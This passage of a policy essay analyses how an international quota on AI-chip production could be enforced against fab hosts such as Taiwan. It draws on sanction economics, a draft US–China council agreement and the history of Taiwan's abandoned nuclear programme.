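In this example, dispersing production makes the threat against Taiwan credible but detection slightly worse. The weaker detection matters little, because with a credible threat and a loss of 120, Taiwan would gain from cheating only if the chance of detection fell below about 8%. Closer monitoring of concentrated fabs could not make up for a threat that isn't credible, because even certain detection does not deter cheating if no penalty follows.

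The last column shows the drawback: countries that sanctioned the United States would lose its chips and, if Washington retaliated, possibly its software, cloud services and export market too. In the simulation by Bhattathiripad and Veetil, the United States was the stronger side in all 79 of its trading relationships. New fabs in Arizona would add to that advantage. A quota might then be fairly enforceable against Taiwan but depend on goodwill for compliance by the United States, the largest new host of fabs.

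Spreading fabs across several countries would avoid replacing one indispensable host with another. Clayton and colleagues' substitution formula roughly estimates the gain. If buyers could switch between hosts fairly easily (ε = 3), losing a host that supplied 90% of their chips would multiply the cost of the input by 3.2. Losing one of two equal hosts would raise it by 41%, and losing one of four by 15%. South Korea and Japan are the obvious candidates, since both already have large chip industries. But the formula assumes that the remaining fabs can increase their output, which a binding quota would forbid unless the agreement made an exception.

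### A council led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues give the clearest account of who might impose sanctions. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would handle monitoring. The council could cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. The cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and modestly expand approved uses, while preventing any country from building up enough chips or spare capacity to develop dangerous AI soon after leaving the agreement.

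Suppose South Korea suspected that Taiwan had exceeded its share. Taiwan would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the council could order an inspection at 24 hours' notice. If it then found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make Taiwan give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes.

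The draft treats force as a last resort, to be used only after trade restrictions and other pressure, except in an emergency. It also reserves force for activities aimed at developing superintelligence, so a modest excess of chips would probably not qualify. Bombing a fab would also destroy the supply the sanctioning countries were trying to keep, and lifting sanctions wouldn't restore it.

The council decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. The United States and China both make AI chips, and neither would be likely to vote for sanctions on itself. The council would therefore have more power over Taiwan and South Korea than over its own members. Even if the council unanimously called for sanctions, other governments would still decide whether to join.

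The draft also requires the council's unanimous approval for any transfer of chipmaking equipment between members, and the council would normally refuse transfers to non-members. China could therefore block new lithography machines for TSMC without formally sanctioning Taiwan, and could also block machines for fabs in Arizona. Governments that wanted to disperse production would need to do much of it before such an agreement took effect, or negotiate approvals in advance.

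### Different costs and motives

China would lose much less than the United States from a sanction limited to accelerators, because American export controls already deny Chinese companies the newest ones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are also considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. A full cut-off would hurt China more, because it also buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan. McKinsey estimated that China would lose more than the United States from such a shortage.

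China might even welcome a shortage of accelerators. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI development much more than China's, partly because China spends as much on its own chip industry each year as the whole US CHIPS Act provided. A ban on Taiwanese accelerators would have a similar effect without a war. American officials would have good reason to ask whether Beijing was trying to enforce the quota or slow its main competitor.

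Suppose a ban would cost the United States 250 and China 10, and compliance is worth 200 to each. If the ban had a 20% chance of securing compliance, each could expect a benefit of 40, so China would vote for it and the United States would veto it. A penalty that took money from TSMC without stopping chip shipments would be easier for both to accept, but China would have little to contribute because its companies buy few leading-edge wafers.

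Beijing's claim to Taiwan makes joint action harder still. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's desire for unification does not depend on the island's chips. Xi Jinping warned President Trump when they met in May 2026 that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. Many people in Taiwan would probably see a sanction backed by China as pressure to accept Chinese rule, even if the stated reason was wafer production. Their government would then find it harder to give way, even over a small breach it would otherwise have corrected.

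The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which governs America's unofficial ties with Taiwan, treats any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by boycott or embargo as a threat to peace in the western Pacific. A sanction over chip production would have a different purpose, but opponents in Congress would surely cite the law if China took part.

China could still help in a less visible way, by refusing to buy the excess chips. Chinese companies want more advanced accelerators than they can get, so they would be likely customers for any that American buyers rejected. If Beijing stopped these companies from buying the excess chips, TSMC would have much less reason to make them. This is probably the most plausible form of joint sanction, because neither country would have to give up accelerators that the quota allowed, and China would not have to put pressure on Taiwan.

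Broader joint sanctions would be plausible if the United States and China feared the breach more than they distrusted each other, for example if Taiwan were supplying a secret project to build superintelligence. For ordinary overproduction, the United States would more likely deal with Taiwan without China, as it has done before over a programme that also alarmed Beijing.

### Taiwan's nuclear programme

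In the late 1960s Taiwan began work that could have led to a nuclear weapon. American intelligence concluded in 1972 that Taiwan wanted the ability to make a bomb, and that a research reactor bought from Canada could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Richard Nixon had visited Beijing that February, and a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered the relationship he was trying to build with China. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified documents to describe what followed.

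American officials were most concerned about reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1973 they warned Taiwan that it could lose American nuclear cooperation, and the Taiwanese foreign minister said the government had dropped plans to buy a reprocessing plant. Three years later they found that Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research was secretly trying to acquire the technology. The US ambassador raised this with Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, who promised to stop, but within months the institute was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing.

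A team of American experts inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites in early 1977. Around the same time, international inspectors discovered an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond that their safeguards did not cover. The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan reorganize its entire nuclear research programme, suspend the reactor and send its plutonium to the United States. Taiwan complied. The official explanation for the shutdown was routine maintenance, so only a few people at the institute knew the real reason.

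Another inspection in 1978 found signs of secret work on uranium enrichment at a military institute. This time Chiang was visibly annoyed. He told the ambassador that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he promised in writing that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

Despite the promise, Taiwan still wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, too quickly for Washington or Beijing to stop it, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant, defected to the United States, as Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American officials then found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material.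 Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Under American pressure, it dismantled the hot cell, shut down the research reactor and gave up its heavy water. The Reagan administration also had the new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign a pledge to renounce nuclear weapons research.

Taiwan's legal status did not prevent nuclear inspections. Taiwan had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970, but in 1971 the UN gave China's seat to Beijing, and Taiwan soon lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) too. The IAEA still kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan also confidentially assured Washington that it considered itself bound by the NPT.

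Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan could declare that it would follow the AI agreement and admit inspectors without becoming a formal member, so Beijing would not have to recognize it as a state. When West German companies wanted to supply Taiwanese reactors, the IAEA told the West German government that it could add their exports to the inventory of items already under safeguards. A similar procedure might work for lithography machines, with the Netherlands making inspections a condition of delivery.

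Taiwan would have more to fear from these inspections than it did from the IAEA's. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing. In a fab, that could include customers' orders and details of manufacturing processes that China's chipmakers would like to have. Taiwan would probably insist that inspectors report only totals, such as the number of accelerators finished each month, and release more only if they found a discrepancy.

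### Why the pressure worked, and what has changed

The United States' strongest advantage was Taiwan's dependence on it for protection. The two countries had a mutual defence treaty until the end of 1979, and American forces were stationed on the island for most of the 1970s. The 1972 intelligence assessment predicted that Taiwan would think carefully before doing anything to endanger that relationship. Burr contrasts Taiwan with India and Pakistan, whose nuclear programmes the United States could not redirect.

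The United States could also act with little harm to its own economy. It supplied nuclear materials and technology to Taiwan, and a 1978 law let it suspend those exports if Taiwan broke its commitments. Losing Taiwan's orders would have hurt some American companies, but no American industry needed Taiwanese plutonium, so the sender cost in the credibility condition was close to zero. Taiwan had good reason to believe the threat, which may be why Washington achieved so much through protests and inspections without imposing broad sanctions.

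Good information mattered as much. American teams visited repeatedly, and the CIA had sources inside the research institute. The United States also monitored Taiwanese scientists by working with them on permitted projects, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Even so, Taiwan's promises in 1973, 1976 and 1978 did not settle the question. A quota would need the same persistence, and its supporters should expect several disputes rather than one decisive confrontation.

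Chips reverse the economic side of this relationship. Closing a plutonium laboratory did the United States no economic harm, but closing a TSMC fab would leave American companies without products they could not get elsewhere. Chiang could also accept humiliating terms in secret, but because Taiwan is now a democracy, a president would have to defend them to voters, the legislature and TSMC's shareholders. That would make public commitments more difficult to obtain, though Taiwan might also find it harder to break them quietly.

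A quota should in one respect be easier to enforce than a ban on a Taiwanese bomb. Taiwan wanted the option of a bomb because it feared an attack from China and doubted that American protection would last. Extra accelerators would bring it only money, unless it wanted them for a military AI programme. Taiwan eventually gave up a weapon that its officials thought might save it, so it might also willingly give up a few billion dollars to keep American support.

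That support would be the United States' main source of leverage outside the chip trade. Washington could delay arms deliveries or reduce military cooperation without stopping production at TSMC's fabs, but doing so would make a Chinese attack more likely. Bloomberg estimates that a year-long blockade would reduce US GDP by $1 trillion. If a delay raised the chance of such a blockade by two percentage points, the expected loss would be $20 billion. A ten-point increase would bring it to $100 billion. These figures exclude any lives lost and the damage to other countries.

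The drawbacks of the threat might therefore be small enough for the United States to use it over a serious breach, but only in a limited form. Using it over a 3% excess of accelerators would look reckless to Taiwan and to other American allies. Beijing would also have a reason to accuse Taiwan of breaches, since each accusation could weaken the island's defences. Visible gestures with little military effect, such as postponing an official visit or a joint programme, would be safer but would put less pressure on Taiwan.

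Hendrycks and colleagues describe another form of pressure that does not target the fabs. They think rival powers can already deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Under a quota, governments could make the same threats against whoever used the excess chips. This might deter a buyer that wanted them for a prohibited training run, but it would do little to deter a chipmaker that had already been paid.

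### Reserves of chips and capacity

Stockpiles would have to be very large to make a full cut-off credible. If the sender cost in the worked example built up evenly over a year, governments would need enough chips to cover the first 7.2 months of shortage. If they used four million accelerators a year at $40,000 each, the accelerators alone would cost about $96 billion.

Such a reserve would contain 2.4 million accelerators. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000, so the reserve could support dozens of the projects the agreement was meant to prevent. He already worries that governments expecting a ban will secretly accumulate chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits production partly to prevent stockpiling. Supporters of a quota could hardly rely on a reserve this large unless inspectors kept it switched off and under seal, perhaps in a third country.

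Ordinary chips would be safer to stockpile than AI accelerators. A reserve of processors and controllers for cars, phones, medical equipment and basic servers would reduce the harm from a full cut-off without helping anyone train a dangerous model. Data centres would still run short of accelerators, but governments that had signed a quota would have accepted some scarcity there. Such a reserve would be one of the few ways to make the threat of a full cut-off more believable without weakening the agreement, though it would take several years of planning and a lot of public money.

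Spare manufacturing capacity raises a similar conflict. If the world's fabs could make six million accelerators a year and the quota allowed four million, production lines for the other two million would be free to make other chips. If those lines were all outside Taiwan, the senders could use them to replace up to half of the permitted supply during a dispute, but a country that left the agreement could use them just as easily. An agreement could let fabs keep the spare capacity and limit the packaging lines needed to finish accelerators, but packaging would then be the bottleneck in a cut-off.

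### Automatic penalties and benefits to withhold

Small penalties meet the credibility condition more easily, provided that no single government can block them, but the council's consensus rule would let any member do so. The World Trade Organization (WTO) solves a similar problem by adopting a ruling in a trade dispute unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. A quota agreement could likewise impose a fixed penalty whenever inspectors confirmed an excess, unless the council unanimously waived it. The penalty would be easiest to take from money that customers had already placed in escrow, because nobody would have to collect it from Taiwan.

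The agreement could also penalize a host country by cutting its future quota. For every accelerator Taiwan made beyond its quota, its next quota might fall by two, while the combined quotas of South Korea and the United States rose by two. World supply would stay the same, and Taiwan would lose business to its competitors. This penalty would require spare capacity elsewhere, and the countries that gained might be too ready to find a breach. It would also fail if Taiwan ignored the lower quota, so it could only supplement other penalties.

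Withholding a benefit works best when the country hosting the fabs values it highly and the sanctioning countries lose little by stopping it. Scher and colleagues make access to AI chips and chipmaking machines a reward for joining their agreement. Access to chips is a strong incentive for most countries but a weak one for Taiwan, which makes them. Refusing to deliver or service Taiwan's lithography machines would also reduce the supply of chips to everyone, including the sanctioning countries.

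International standing might be more useful. Taiwan has spent decades trying to take part in organizations that exclude it, and its government would greatly value a formal role in monitoring AI chips. Other members could suspend that role during a dispute with almost no harm to themselves, but China would probably object to Taiwan being offered it. Security cooperation and favourable trade terms with the United States are more realistic, because Washington can grant or withhold them without China's approval.

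Governments could also withhold permission to run the chips. Scher and colleagues mention locks that would stop a new AI chip from working unless several governments regularly renewed its licence. They have in mind a country that leaves the agreement, but the same governments could refuse licences for chips made beyond a quota. The excess chips would be worthless even to a buyer outside the agreement, and the senders would lose nothing they had been promised. This would satisfy both conditions better than almost any trade sanction. The main doubt is whether the locks would withstand a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that sufficiently secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. Chips already in use would need other controls.

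### Seats for host states

Scher and colleagues would allow their council to admit countries with particular leverage over AI development, which Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have. A host country that helped set its own quota would be more likely to regard it as fair, and would have more to lose if the agreement collapsed. A council seat could therefore reduce the gain from cheating, though it would not make a cut-off less damaging to the countries imposing it.

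But under the consensus rule, every new member would gain a veto. Taiwan could block sanctions on itself, and South Korea might block them to discourage similar action against its memory makers. The simplest remedy would be to bar members from voting on their own cases. Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to accept that rule for themselves, and smaller hosts might then refuse it too. The draft already offers a weaker alternative, in which selected countries can join the council's debates and see sensitive information but can't vote.

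The terms of Taiwan's participation would need careful wording. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory" and attends the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as "Chinese Taipei", so Beijing has tolerated its presence in economic bodies that do not treat it as a state. A seat alongside the other hosts on a technical committee on chip production seems much more achievable than one on a council that could authorize military action.

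### Keeping the hosts dependent on one another

No country can currently make leading accelerators alone. If Taiwan abandoned the quota and produced as much as it could, the countries that supply its fabs could stop it from expanding for long. Governments might accept the resulting chip shortage, because the alternative would be the collapse of the agreement and an uncontrolled increase in AI computing.

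This mutual dependence offers much less protection against small breaches. South Korea would be unlikely to stop selling memory worth tens of billions of dollars because Taiwan had made 2% too many accelerators. The dependence is therefore more useful as a safeguard against leaving the agreement than as an everyday means of enforcement. The draft's withdrawal rule is far more drastic, since it would require a departing country to surrender or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. If Taiwan left, enforcing that rule would destroy most of the world's supply of accelerators, so Taiwan could reasonably doubt that anyone would insist on it.

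Efforts to become self-sufficient could gradually remove the safeguard. If the United States or China could make every part of an accelerator, other host countries would have little leverage over it. Governments that want some domestic production for security therefore have to decide how much is enough.

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* offers one way to set such a limit. Suppose a country uses 100 accelerators and wants to make at least 40 itself. Importers need a certificate for each accelerator they bring in, and exporters receive one for each they sell abroad. If the government also auctions 60 certificates, imports can exceed exports by no more than 60, so the country must make at least 40. In the paper's simplest model, two countries that meet their targets with uncoordinated tariffs and subsidies trade no more than half of all products. If they use certificates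 instead, they continue to trade all of them.

Applied to chips, such a target could give the United States enough capacity to withstand a dispute while leaving it dependent on other hosts for the rest. The certificates would not enforce the quota, and fabs would still take years to build. But they would give governments an agreed point at which to stop adding capacity. That matters because production in Arizona makes a sanction on Taiwan more believable, but too much of it would make the United States the host that nobody can punish.
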